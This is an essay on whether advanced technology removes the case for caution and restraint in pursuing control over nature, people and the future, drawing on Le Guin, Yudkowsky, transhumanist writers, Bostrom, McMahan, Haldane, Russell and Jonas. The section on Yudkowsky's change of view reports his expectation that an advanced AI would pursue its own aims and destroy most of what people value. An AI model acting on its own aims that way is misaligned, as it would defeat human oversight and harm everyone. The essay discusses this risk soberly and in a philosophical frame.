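# Does technological advance remove the case for caution in pursuing control over the world?

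## The argument and the terms it uses

People who warn against seeking control over nature, other people or the future usually point to some defect in whoever would exercise it. They say that humans cannot foresee the effects of their actions, lack the strength to finish what they start, or are too selfish to be trusted with the result. Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits, expect technology to repair many of these defects. The question is whether the warning would still apply to people who no longer had them.

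The philosopher Joe Carlsmith approached this question in his essay *On green* (2024) through two works of fantasy whose wizards give opposite advice. In Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* (1968), a boy named Ged becomes apprentice to Ogion, a wizard who once stopped an earthquake by speaking to a mountain. Ogion hardly uses his magic, and he lets the rain fall when other wizards would turn it away. This frustrates Ged, who learns the reasoning only later, at a school for wizards. The world is in balance, or "Equilibrium", and a wizard's power can shake it. The school teaches him not to change even a pebble "until you know what good and evil will follow on that act".

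Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, presents the other side of the argument in his story *The Sword of Good* (2009). Hirou, a reader of fantasy novels, finds himself in a magical world as heir to an empire and bearer of a legendary sword. The wizard Dolf tells him that a Lord of Dark means to cast a spell that will destroy the Equilibrium and put a single will in charge of everything, including the fabric of the world. When Hirou meets the Lord of Dark, he replies that there is no Equilibrium. He says the wizards use the word "at only and exactly those times that you don't want to bother". They feed themselves and heal their friends with no thought of balance, he says, but invoke it when the hungry and the sick need help. Hirou remembers that Dolf used magic to heal a scratch on a companion's arm, and that the whole party rode past a legless beggar. He kills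 Dolf and lets the Lord of Dark finish the spell.

Carlsmith wonders whether Yudkowsky had Le Guin's wizards in mind, and he reads the spell as a metaphor for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. The speech is powerful, but it is less of a refutation than it sounds. Yudkowsky explains in his acknowledgments that the story grew out of a conversation about "suspension of moral disbelief", his name for the way readers overlook a wrong when no character remarks on it. The Lord of Dark does remark on the wrong, and he shows that Dolf is a hypocrite. But a hypocrite can hold a sound principle, just as a doctor who smokes may be right about cigarettes. The speech leaves open whether it is safe to remake a world one does not understand. It would also be harder to accuse Ogion of hypocrisy, since he gets wet along with everybody else, though Carlsmith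 thinks Yudkowsky would still fault Le Guin's wizards for doing too little to improve their world.

### Control, restraint and caution

Control is the ability to make what happens match one's aims. It comes in degrees, and its object may be a river, one's own moods, another person or the distant future. An umbrella gives a little control. Elsewhere in the same series of essays, Carlsmith discusses an ambition at the far end of the range, a wish for extreme control over the universe that comes from deep mistrust of both nature and "bare intelligence." The Lord of Dark's spell also belongs at that end. Someone can object to the spell without objecting to the umbrella, and much of the disagreement about control is over how much of it is objectionable.

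Restraint means declining to acquire or use control that one could have. Ogion shows restraint when he lets the rain fall on him although he could stop it with magic. A goatherd without magic who gets wet in the same rain isn't showing restraint, because he couldn't have stopped it.

Caution here means holding back because one may be wrong, either about what an act will do or about whether the outcome is good. An engineer may forecast to the metre how much of a valley a dam will flood and still be unsure whether the electricity is worth the loss. Le Guin's phrase about knowing "what good and evil will follow" covers both kinds of error. Better instruments plainly improve forecasts, but it is much less clear how far they could help people judge whether an outcome is good.

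Caution is one of several motives for restraint. An agent who could not be wrong would, by definition, have no need for caution, but might still have other reasons for restraint. Proving that technology can remove the need for caution therefore doesn't show that it removes the need for restraint.

### Two kinds of weakness

In this debate, "weakness" can mean either incapacity, which is lacking the power to succeed, or moral weakness, which is being selfish, short-sighted or corruptible. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. A dictator with a large army, for example, has very little incapacity but may have a great deal of moral weakness.

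Incapacity is a reason not to try. To use one of Carlsmith's examples, nobody should spend their life working on a perpetual motion machine. A person who can do nothing has nothing to refrain from, so incapacity matters most to restraint when someone has enough power to begin but too little to finish. For example, a town that can build a dam but cannot afford to maintain it would do better to leave the river alone. Moral weakness is a reason not to want the attempt to succeed, because the person would misuse the result.

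Technology directly reduces incapacity, because more powerful tools let people do more. But stronger tools don't make their owners kinder, and incapacity has always limited the harm that selfish people can do, so removing it alone may leave everyone worse off. In Le Guin's *The Farthest Shore*, a later Earthsea novel, Ged, by then a great wizard, punishes a man called Cob for dabbling in necromancy, partly out of pride in his own superior power. Cob becomes more obsessed with conquering death and does enormous damage. Ged had enough power to punish Cob, but he was proud and failed to foresee the consequences.

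The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think people should look for another technology, one that works on the moral defect itself. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* they argue that to be good, a person must both know what is good and want it strongly enough to override selfishness, favouritism towards relatives and hostility to strangers. They suggest that this is why morals have improved so little compared with technology since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, despite all the moral education in between. They are therefore interested in "moral bioenhancement", the use of biological means such as drugs to strengthen moral motives. They concede that such techniques are not imminent and may arrive too late.

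John Harris, their best-known critic, replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist in large part of cognitive enhancement, or making people think better. If he is right, technology that reduces ignorance would tend to reduce much of our moral weakness too, whereas on Persson and Savulescu's view a society could become brilliant and stay as selfish as it was. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a protocol for a review of the ethical arguments, reports critics' further objection to engineering better motives, which is that people disagree about right and wrong and so also disagree about what would count as a moral improvement.

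Yudkowsky's story distinguishes good intentions from wisdom. The Sword of Good kills anyone unworthy who touches it, and the Lord of Dark, who does not trust himself, insists on touching it before his spell completes. He survives, but Hirou warns him that the Sword tests only for good intentions and that what empowers a hero "does not make us wise". So the Lord of Dark ends the story with unlimited power and proof that he means well, but his knowledge has not been tested. Carlsmith is also uneasy about Hirou, who kills a man on request without asking why the death is necessary or whether there is another way.

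### The argument in three steps

Carlsmith sets out how people who do not share the outlook of Le Guin's wizards tend to explain it. Those who prize knowledge take it as a reminder that the world is too complicated to steer with confidence. Those who prize power hear advice against struggling with what one is too weak to change, such as the eventual heat death of the universe. People who think mainly in terms of moral rules see a worry about trampling on the rights and interests of others. Anyone who accepts only the explanations from ignorance and weakness has the makings of a short argument:

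1. The case for restraint rests on the ignorance and weakness of those who would exercise control.
2. Advanced technology removes ignorance and weakness.
3. So, once people have advanced technology, the case for restraint lapses.

Carlsmith himself asks whether the need for restraint will shrink as knowledge and power grow. In Yudkowsky's picture of the future, advanced AI will leave the world full of both. Carlsmith answers "Maybe somewhat," but he does not expect the need to vanish.

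The conclusion follows only if both premises are stronger than they first appear. The case for restraint must rest *entirely* on these defects, and technology must remove them, or at least reduce them until what is left no longer matters. "Weakness" must also mean the same thing in both steps. If it means incapacity, step 2 is easy to believe, but step 1 leaves out one of the most common fears about power, that its holders will abuse it. If it means moral weakness, step 1 is more plausible, but step 2 becomes a bold prediction about technologies that hardly exist. Some of the argument's appeal may come from switching between the two meanings.

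A critic of step 1 holds that there are also reasons for restraint that have nothing to do with anybody's defects. A conditional reason for restraint holds only while the agent is ignorant, incapable or morally weak. Someone who cannot tell a death cap from an edible mushroom has an excellent conditional reason to leave wild mushrooms alone, but she loses it once she can reliably tell them apart. An independent reason for restraint would hold even for an agent with none of these defects. A guest who comes across her host's diary has an independent reason to leave it closed, even if she would understand every line and never repeat or misuse a word, because the diary is his and he has not offered it.

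Many familiar cases of restraint rest on both kinds of reason. A father may decline to choose his daughter's career because he might choose badly and also because the life is hers. Perfect foresight would remove only the first reason. In such cases technology weakens the argument for restraint without destroying it, and how much of the argument survives depends on how much of it rested on the second reason.

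Le Guin's text is mixed in the same way. The rule about the pebble is conditional on its face, because the word "until" leaves a wizard who knew what would follow free to act. But in the same passage a wizard's power must also "serve need", and a wizard who knew everything could still meddle where there was no need. Elsewhere in the novel, Ged hears that as a man's power grows and his knowledge widens, the way he can follow grows narrower, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from step 3. Carlsmith believes that the explanations from ignorance, weakness and moral rules leave out, among other things, respect for what already exists and pleasure in what one does not control.

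A more practical doubt about step 2 is that technology might cure some forms of ignorance and leave others, or cure incapacity and leave greed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines biomedical enhancement as the use of medical interventions to improve people beyond what health requires. It notes that such interventions alter particular traits, not whole persons, and that most involve trade-offs. A longer life may come with prolonged frailty. A drug that sharpened memory would not show that its users had become more honest, and even many successful enhancements would not by themselves produce an agent free of the defects mentioned in step 1.

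Even if both steps are true, the conclusion applies only to an agent who already has the technology, and no such agent is making decisions now. Similarly, a medical student who will be a fine surgeon in ten years is not yet allowed to operate. Choosing whether to build very powerful technology, and how fast, is itself a choice about acquiring control, and the people making it are still as ignorant and weak as people have always been. Every conditional reason for caution therefore still applies to them, and the argument does not justify rushing to build the technology.

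Losing a reason against control is also not the same as gaining a reason for it. If a neighbour's fierce dog dies, other people lose a reason to keep out of his garden, but they do not gain a reason to go in. A wizard with perfect knowledge and no particular purpose might let the rain fall just as Ogion does. The Lord of Dark does have purposes. He points to hunger and plague, and he promises to bring a dead man back to life. This positive half of his case does not depend on the three steps. If these reasons are strong enough, they may justify acting while much is still unknown.

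Even when a reason for caution no longer applies, people can disagree about who must make the next argument. Someone who treats freedom to act as the default will say that pursuing control needs no further defence. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the memory of twentieth-century eugenics tends to shift the burden onto advocates of human enhancement, who must first show how their proposals differ from the attempts to "breed better people".

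### Transhumanism

Transhumanists are the people most likely to accept step 2, but they may not all accept the rest of the argument. In a message of April 1998, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the movement's founding writers, gave the definition he had been using in conversation, that people "can and should use technology" to overcome their biological limits and change what human life is like. This combines a forecast with a moral claim, and a person might accept either without the other. In *What is Transhumanism?*, an essay first written the same year, Bostrom describes the movement as rejecting the assumption that the human condition is basically constant, with human nature staying the same even as wealth grows and cultures change. *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism*, in Philosophy Now, quotes a later definition of his that adds greater control over one's own mental states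 and moods. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, cautions that differing perspectives have formed within the movement and that speaking of "the" philosophy of transhumanism is a little daring.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is the closest thing transhumanism has to a creed. It has eight short points, and the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted it, after revisions, in March 2009. It expresses the hope of overcoming ageing, involuntary suffering, the shortcomings of human thought and confinement to one planet. It is also more cautious than the movement's reputation might suggest. Its third point is that some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of most or even all of what people value, and that "not all change is progress". The next points call for careful deliberation about how to reduce the risks, and for a social order that can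 carry out responsible decisions. It lists priorities for heavy funding, including the reduction of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and the improvement of "human foresight and wisdom".

That last item is hard to reconcile with step 2 as a statement of fact, because there would be no need to call for urgent spending on wisdom if technology were going to deliver it anyway. The Declaration treats the removal of ignorance as work still to do, and it doesn't conclude that caution should end when the work is finished. It also asks policy makers to respect autonomy and individual rights, without suggesting that this duty ends once they know enough, and it favours wide personal choice over whether and how to use the new technologies. Control would then lie with many people, each deciding mainly about their own body and mind, unlike the single will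 in Dolf's prophecy.

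## The case that restraint should end when ignorance and weakness do

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, repeat a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. If that is true, a sick person in 1850 had good reason to avoid doctors, and that reason faded as doctors learned more and acquired better tools. Few people think any deeper reason to avoid doctors remained once treatment worked. Transhumanists expect many of today's reasons for restraint to fade in the same way.

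Their positive case also comes from medicine. Doctors treat disease so that people can live longer, think clearly and feel well, and people still want these things when they are healthy. Bostrom and Roache (2008) write in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* that transhumanists would develop enhancements "in the same way and for the same reasons" as therapies. Bostrom and Roache also doubt that anybody can say where therapy ends. Suppose a treatment gave a man of 80 the stamina, eyesight and reaction time he had in his twenties. It sounds like therapy because it would restore something he had lost, but it also sounds like enhancement because it would make him far fitter than a healthy man of 80 normally is. It is hard to believe that he should have to wait until philosophers agree on which it is before he takes it.

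Longer life is probably Bostrom and Roache's best example. They cite estimates that curing all heart disease would add only about seven years to life expectancy in the United States, and curing all cancer about three, because an old person who escapes one illness soon dies of another. Without ageing, people would keep the low yearly risk of death they had in their late teens or early twenties, and life expectancy would be around 1,000 years. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would lose its meaning as people finished or abandoned the projects that made it their own. Bostrom and Roache answer that people choose projects to fit the time they expect to have, and that someone who expected to live for centuries could set out to learn every instrument in the orchestra. They add that even if Williams were right, this would not entitle anyone to stop others from living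 such a life. They see great reason to speed up research into ageing, and a transhumanist can count the deaths in the meantime against caution.

In this form, the case starts from benefits that nearly everyone accepts and does not depend on a desire for power. On this view, the fear of accidents is a serious objection that may one day no longer apply. Anyone who still objected then would have to identify some other harm or wrong.

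### Who holds the bold version

Many academic defenders of enhancement hold only a modest version of this view, in which people should decide case by case whether to show restraint. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, argue that anyone who objects to enhancement in general must define it in a way that excludes shoes, tea and literacy, and then show that the difference matters morally. If nobody can do both, people should judge enhancements "on a case-by-case basis", asking of each one who gets it, who decides and what its drawbacks are. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan takes much the same position in the same volume. Someone who agrees with them may still refuse a particular drug, even in a thousand years, because better knowledge would make such verdicts more accurate without making all of them favourable.

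The bold version of this argument is that no case for restraint remains once ignorance and weakness are gone. Few writers, if any, say this outright, though several come close or supply part of the argument. Bostrom and Savulescu report the view of Tony Coady, a Catholic philosopher, that people who use the phrase "playing God" in a secular sense fear unjustified confidence in human knowledge, power and virtue. If that is the whole complaint, it could not apply to an agent whose confidence was justified. Coady does not suggest that human beings will ever be in that position.

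Max More's "Letter to Mother Nature" (1999) is bolder in tone. He thanks nature for making human beings, criticises how well it made them, and announces a series of amendments to the human constitution, starting with an end to ageing and death. But he also promises to make them cautiously. The philosopher Guy Kahane defends a presumption in favour of mastery, which is more modest than the bold version because other reasons can defeat it. The best evidence for the bold version comes from more limited arguments, in which a writer tries to show that one familiar ground for restraint depends on ignorance.

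### Why people have not already evolved to be better

The accusation of hubris is hard to answer because it concerns an attitude more than a plan. Bostrom and Sandberg suspect that a practical worry often lies behind it. A mechanic has to know a fair amount about how a car works to improve it, and a human brain is vastly more complicated than a car. Even repairs go wrong, and by the figures they cite, medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States. Natural selection has also produced systems that no human engineer can match.

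They turn this worry into a question to ask about any enhancement that looks attractive, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If human bodies could easily have evolved to make the substance in a memory-strengthening pill but did not, better memory may have a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a revision of the earlier chapter, mentions laboratory mice that scientists engineered to have better memories. The mice also became more sensitive to pain.

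A proposer can meet the challenge by showing that the tradeoffs have changed since humans evolved. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent of a newborn's. When food was scarce, a larger or more active brain would have taken energy from other organs or forced people to spend more time foraging, and a larger head would have made birth more dangerous. In rich countries, food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Someone who wanted to slightly prolong brain growth in infancy could therefore explain both why evolution had not done so and why the old drawbacks matter less. Many people would gladly burn more calories to have more mental energy. The same reasoning does not justify taking modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, because sleep does more than save energy. Scientists understand its other functions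 poorly, and plentiful food does not replace them.

A change may also be good for people even though it never helped them reproduce. Bostrom and Sandberg call this value discordance. Contraception is the plainest example. They also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Early humans with unusual compassion might have spared enemies who later came back to fight, or given away more help than they received. They would have left fewer descendants as a result, but a modern society might welcome such behavior. Someone proposing the drug must still identify an effect of this kind. If nobody can think how the drug would have reduced reproduction, Bostrom and Sandberg take that as a warning that it may have a serious side effect nobody has noticed.

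Natural selection also cannot do some things and has not had time to do others. Living cells, for example, probably cannot make diamond tooth enamel. Selection proceeds by small steps and gets stuck when the next step makes things worse. Early humans might have done better without an appendix, but a small appendix is more prone to appendicitis than a large one, so there may have been no gradual way to get rid of it. Selection is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 of a population to half of it. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so a 10 per cent advantage cuts it to 92 generations. The ability to digest milk in adulthood began to spread in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35 per cent of adults have it. It would be odd to call it hubris when the rest take a pill that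 contains the missing enzyme.

Explanations of this kind are easier to check than a charge of arrogance. A critic who thinks it arrogant to prolong brain growth can argue that the energy savings mattered less than Bostrom and Sandberg suppose, or that early maturity serves another purpose. Biologists can then look for evidence of either claim.

Bostrom and Sandberg accept much of the case for caution. If nobody has a plausible idea why a trait is as it is, they advise great caution unless other evidence, such as long experience or animal trials, is reassuring. If the best explanation is that changing the trait would do harm, they expect the change to fail or backfire. If rival explanations support different conclusions, they would weigh the probabilities or look for more evidence. Even a good answer removes only one reason for expecting failure, and doctors would still have to run clinical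 trials. They say that attempting an enhancement that does not meet the challenge may be "unwise, short-sighted, and hubristic".

The 2021 version changes little in the method, apart from renaming evolutionary restrictions "evolutionary incapacity". It adds a comparison with G. K. Chesterton's argument that a reformer who sees no use in a fence across a road should find out what it is for before anyone lets him remove it. More important for the bold version, Bostrom and colleagues now suggest that one root of moral unease about enhancement may be "fundamentally prudential rather than ethical". They also write that the need for their method "would disappear" if someone had a complete and accurate understanding of the biology involved. This applies the bold version to a single kind of caution. They do not expect such understanding in the foreseeable future, so in practice they still recommend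 that caution.

Bostrom and colleagues also answer the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who had accused the original chapter of assuming that evolution produces near-optimal designs. They reply that anyone who overrates evolution will find the challenge harder to meet, which would cause false alarms but justify more confidence in any enhancement that passed. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2014) grant that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain some truth, and they want cautionary rules for deliberate genetic change. They also stress that natural selection wastes life and often causes massive suffering. A critic in *The New Atlantis* objects to the ambition of breaking those chains, arguing that biology, like a society's customs, is too complex for people to redesign with confidence. The critic adds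 that living well with imperfection is a task for "ethical reflection and action". The comparison with customs also rests on our ignorance, but the remark about imperfection might hold even for someone who understood biology completely.

A larger gap in the method is that the evolution heuristic helps people who do not know what a change will do, but does not help them decide whether the result would be good. To judge whether a change that was bad for reproduction would still be good for people, a proposer needs a list of good traits, and Bostrom and Sandberg say that the method can take any list as an input. Theirs includes longevity, musicality and compassion. A general who put ruthlessness at the top of his list could use the same procedure to get approval for a drug that produced it.

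### Whether less would be better

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) grant that nobody can foresee all the long-term consequences of raising human intelligence, and that even someone who could might not know whether they were good on balance. People therefore have to rely partly on intuition, and Bostrom and Ord think that removing a strong bias can sometimes improve intuition more than collecting facts does. They focus on status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the present one.

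Psychologists and economists have found a good deal of evidence for status quo bias. In one study that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers offered six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep what they had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep what they had and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both groups already had the service that suited them.

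Bostrom and Ord look for a similar coincidence in opinions about enhancement. Some people believe that a safe way of making everyone more intelligent would do more harm than good, perhaps because people would grow bored sooner or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would then be good. Most people who reject an increase reject a decrease too, which commits them to thinking that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take a wide range of values usually has few such points, so it would be surprising if human intelligence happened to be at one. People who think it is therefore have the burden of explaining why, and if they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

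People who oppose a change can sometimes explain why. Natural selection has probably kept the ratio of heart size to body size about right. The United States may be sensible to keep its units of measurement, even if metric units are better, because switching would be expensive. A small possible gain may not justify the risk of a large loss. And people who care only about those who will exist anyway may see no moral reason to create cleverer children.

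Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these explanations works for intelligence. The conditions that limited the size of the brain have changed. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula once, but the benefits would last. Cleverer people might create new dangers, but they would also be better at dealing with pandemics. And people who see no reason to select for greater intelligence usually think it would be bad to select for less, so they have to explain why. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a distant relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as clever as people are now. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or science, and would have had neither if it had decided to stay as it was.

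A second version of the test, the double reversal test, addresses objections about the drawbacks of making a change. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and people use it, as it seems obvious they should. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear. As the damage heals, people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would suggest adding more of the chemical to the water to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would also have been good to raise it by the same amount if the chemical had never been in the water.

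The weakness of the poison story is that a woman might refuse to poison the water because poisoning people is wrong, so her refusal would not show whether she believed greater intelligence would have good consequences. Bostrom and Ord say that they are asking only about consequences and leave open whether moral rules forbid some ways of producing them. They also admit that it is hard to tell whether certain critics, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, object to the effects of an intervention or to the mere exercise of control. Someone who objects to control as such may have no view about the best level of intelligence.

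Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. This is a problem for transhumanists, many of whom hope for very large changes. A person can fail to explain why ten more points of IQ would be bad without losing the argument about minds far beyond human understanding. Clarke (2016) argues in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Bostrom and Ord also mention that their opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new, which the reversal test does not detect.

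### Predators and perfect foresight

The argument also applies, on a much larger scale, to wild nature. In the National Humanities Center's *The Meat Eaters* (2010), the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan asks whether people ought to gradually replace carnivorous species with herbivorous ones, or alter the genes of carnivores so that their descendants ate plants, if they could do so with little sacrifice. He concedes that it would be unwise to try now, because human ignorance of the effects remains "profound". Without predators, herbivores might multiply until they starved, dying more slowly and in greater numbers than before. But McMahan regards this as an objection to acting now. He wants people to settle their values in advance, in case science someday allows them to predict the short- and long-term effects with high confidence.

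McMahan argues that suffering is bad for a zebra whether a hunter or a lion causes it. People therefore have a moral reason to prevent it, although a weaker one than their reason not to cause it. The main limit is that intervening must not do more harm than it prevents, and people might be able to stay within that limit if they understood ecology well enough. McMahan concludes that there is reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species, but he does not claim that people have a duty to bring it about.

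He expects readers to accuse him of playing God, and he thinks they apply the charge selectively. They condemn a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection at her request, but accept one who gives her a painkiller knowing it will kill her as a side effect. He also denies that any deity exists whose rights people could usurp. To those who say that ending predation would be against nature, he replies that nature is not an agent, let alone a wise one. Human activity is already driving many thousands of species to extinction, so he thinks people can no longer choose to leave nature alone and should at least think about which effects they want to have.

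One objection from environmental ethics would hold however much ecology advanced. Holmes Rolston III, one of the founders of the field, finds value in predation itself because it has shaped both the deer's speed and the cat's strength. If he is right, the world would lose something worth keeping even if a planner with perfect foresight removed every lion without disturbing anything else. McMahan discusses a related view of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who observed that people tend to treat species as sacred. They do not think the world would be worse if it had always had fewer kinds of birds, and they feel no need to engineer new ones, but they think it important that a species that now exists "not be extinguished by us". On this view, a new species of plant-eating cat would not make up for the loss of the lion.

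McMahan answers that species are loose groupings biologists make for convenience. The usual criterion is the ability to interbreed, and he cannot see why that should give donkeys a special value that mules lack. He also points out that countless species died out before humans appeared. If new species could not make up for the loss of old ones, it would apparently have been better for the earliest species to survive, in which case humans would never have existed.

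Neither answer is decisive. There may be good reasons not to level a mountain even if it has no exact edge. The argument about the earliest species is a problem for the view that every extinction is an irreparable loss, but Dworkin's concern, as McMahan quotes it, is with extinctions that humans cause, and humans did not cause the extinction of the trilobites.

A reader who commented on McMahan's National Humanities Center essay, a scientist and strict vegetarian, asked why people who want to end animal suffering should not painlessly end all animal life. McMahan can reject that proposal because he says in the essay that it is good for animal life to continue. But he is then relying on a value other than preventing suffering, and Rolston could ask him to value the lion's way of life too. Learning more about ecology would not settle that disagreement.

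### Yudkowsky's change of view

McMahan is prepared to wait until people know enough. Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay that Carlsmith quotes, wanted to reach the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform the world, as quickly as possible. He wrote that he had "had it" with torture chambers, old age, world hunger and 150,000 deaths a day, and that none of it was necessary. He called reaching the Singularity "the Interim Meaning of Life", and the word "interim" suggests that he did not claim to know the final meaning. He seems to have thought that people did not need to be wise enough to run the future themselves if they could build something wise enough to do it.

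Yudkowsky later disavowed everything he had written before 2002, and he now opposes building advanced AI quickly. He expects such a system would probably pursue its own aims and destroy most of what people value. But he did not adopt the outlook of Le Guin's wizards. Carlsmith finds that Yudkowsky's philosophy still requires somebody to steer the universe well. If programmers learned to give an AI the aims they intended, Yudkowsky would have them build it to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In 1996 he hoped a superhuman machine would cure human ignorance, but he now thinks people must first overcome much of it themselves, or the machine will be a disaster.

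## The case that greater power calls for more caution

Medicine is a reassuring example for the transhumanist case partly because its mistakes have usually been small enough to survive, count and learn from. A bad doctor in 1850 could kill only the patients he saw. Writers who have considered technologies with larger mistakes often conclude that greater power calls for more caution. They can accept that the need for caution comes from human ignorance and faults, and still deny that technology reduces that need, because technology may add power faster than it removes the ignorance and faults.

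### Daedalus and Icarus

In *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) predicted wind farms that would store their energy as liquid hydrogen and laboratories that would grow babies outside the womb. He anticipated the objection that man armed with science is like "a baby with a box of matches". He answered with an example from the newspapers. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries without effect, he argued, but then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that nations had to form the beginnings of an international government, the League of Nations. He thought applied science tends to magnify injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and put a stop to them.

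On this view, mankind learns from disasters as a baby learns from getting burnt. Haldane conceded that it might take another world war or two to convince the majority. If such a war ruined the chance of organising the whole planet, he supposed that mankind would have to wait a couple of thousand years for another, a period he called negligible to a student of geology. But that is a long time by ordinary human standards, and mankind can't learn from a disaster that wipes it out. Haldane admitted that nobody could tell whether man would survive his new powers, and he found the prospect hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers".

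He also noticed that most virtues are a matter of degree, so a change in the scale of human power can make a good action bad. Patriotism did limited harm when armies had poor weapons, but better weapons had made it a threat to the world. On this view, people who are no more ignorant or selfish than their grandparents may still need more restraint, because the same faults now do more damage.

Bertrand Russell replied within the year in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), where he feared that science would serve the power of dominant groups more than anyone's happiness. He compared human beings to dogs, which overeat when food is easy to get because they inherit the appetite of wolves that had to struggle for it. He argued that human instincts for power and rivalry developed when people could do little to act on them, and that industry had suddenly let people do much more. "Science is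 no substitute for virtue," he wrote. It lets rulers achieve their purposes more fully, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are bad, and Russell thought they were mostly bad.

Russell considered using science to supply the virtue. If kindness depends on the glands, he suggested, a secret society of physiologists could kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would want to do this only if they were already kind. Otherwise they would make their fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Persson and Savulescu's proposal for moral bioenhancement faces the same difficulty. Russell also warned reformers against imagining that people like themselves will carry out their reforms. If eugenics ever worked, he expected it to produce the type of person "desired by the average official". He himself hoped that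 one group would impose a world government by force, but he ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

Later events do not clearly favour either man. The League failed to prevent a second world war, as Russell might have expected. The victors then founded the United Nations, and no third world war has followed, which fits Haldane's view better. But people can only collect evidence about catastrophes that somebody survived, so a record of survival is weak evidence that Haldane's method is safe.

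### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

Russell worried mainly about moral weakness. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas put more emphasis on ignorance in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). According to Berdinesen (2023), the book's fundamental thesis is that the promises of modern technology have turned into a threat, and that the two cannot be separated.

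Jonas argues that earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on neighbours and the near future because few acts had much effect beyond them. Modern technology can alter the whole biosphere and the lives of distant generations, and its effects accumulate. As Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* explains, people can scarcely calculate the results of such acts by analogy with the past. Technical knowledge has therefore outgrown the knowledge needed to predict its effects. Jonas concludes that when the stakes are this high, people should give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss.

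Jonas gives several reasons why the two should not count equally. A large change to a system that works has many more ways to go wrong than to go right. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can recover from errors, whereas technology takes large steps quickly. Technological projects also gather momentum, so people who were free to start one may find it hard to turn back later. Finally, what is at stake does not belong to the people taking the risk. A man may risk his own savings, but in Jonas's view nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

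Jonas recommends a "heuristics of fear". This is partly a method of discovery, because people often find out what they value only when they imagine losing it. Scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, the idea that policy makers may act against a threat before scientists have fully established that it is real.

One difficulty with giving bad forecasts extra weight is that anyone can make one about anything, including restraint. A country that bans genetic engineering, for example, may lack a vaccine when it needs one. If that forecast also gets extra weight, the rule no longer favours holding back. Jonas can reply that his absolute prohibition covers only threats to humanity as a whole, but only more technology could avert some threats of that size, such as an asteroid or a natural pandemic.

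The word "essence" raises a different problem. A threat to humanity's existence is bad by almost anyone's standards, so the duty to avoid it gives a conditional reason for restraint, which would no longer apply to people who could be sure of avoiding the threat. Transhumanists hope to change much of what Jonas would count as humanity's essence. If changing it is wrong even when the change goes as planned, Jonas also has an independent reason for restraint, but he needs a separate argument for it.

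Critics have also called Jonas an eco-authoritarian because he suggested that tyranny and even a "noble lie" might be necessary to halt an ecological crisis. Some defenders read those suggestions as part of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into changing while they still have a choice. On either reading, Jonas shows how an argument for caution towards nature can lead to recommending extensive control over people.

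A 2010 blog post in The New Atlantis made an argument like Jonas's against transhumanists. It argues that global warming shows people can easily alter complex systems they did not design but cannot easily predict or control them. The post imagines enthusiasts in the 1970s releasing huge amounts of carbon dioxide to prevent global cooling. They would have had a scientific hypothesis, good intentions and the means to act on both.

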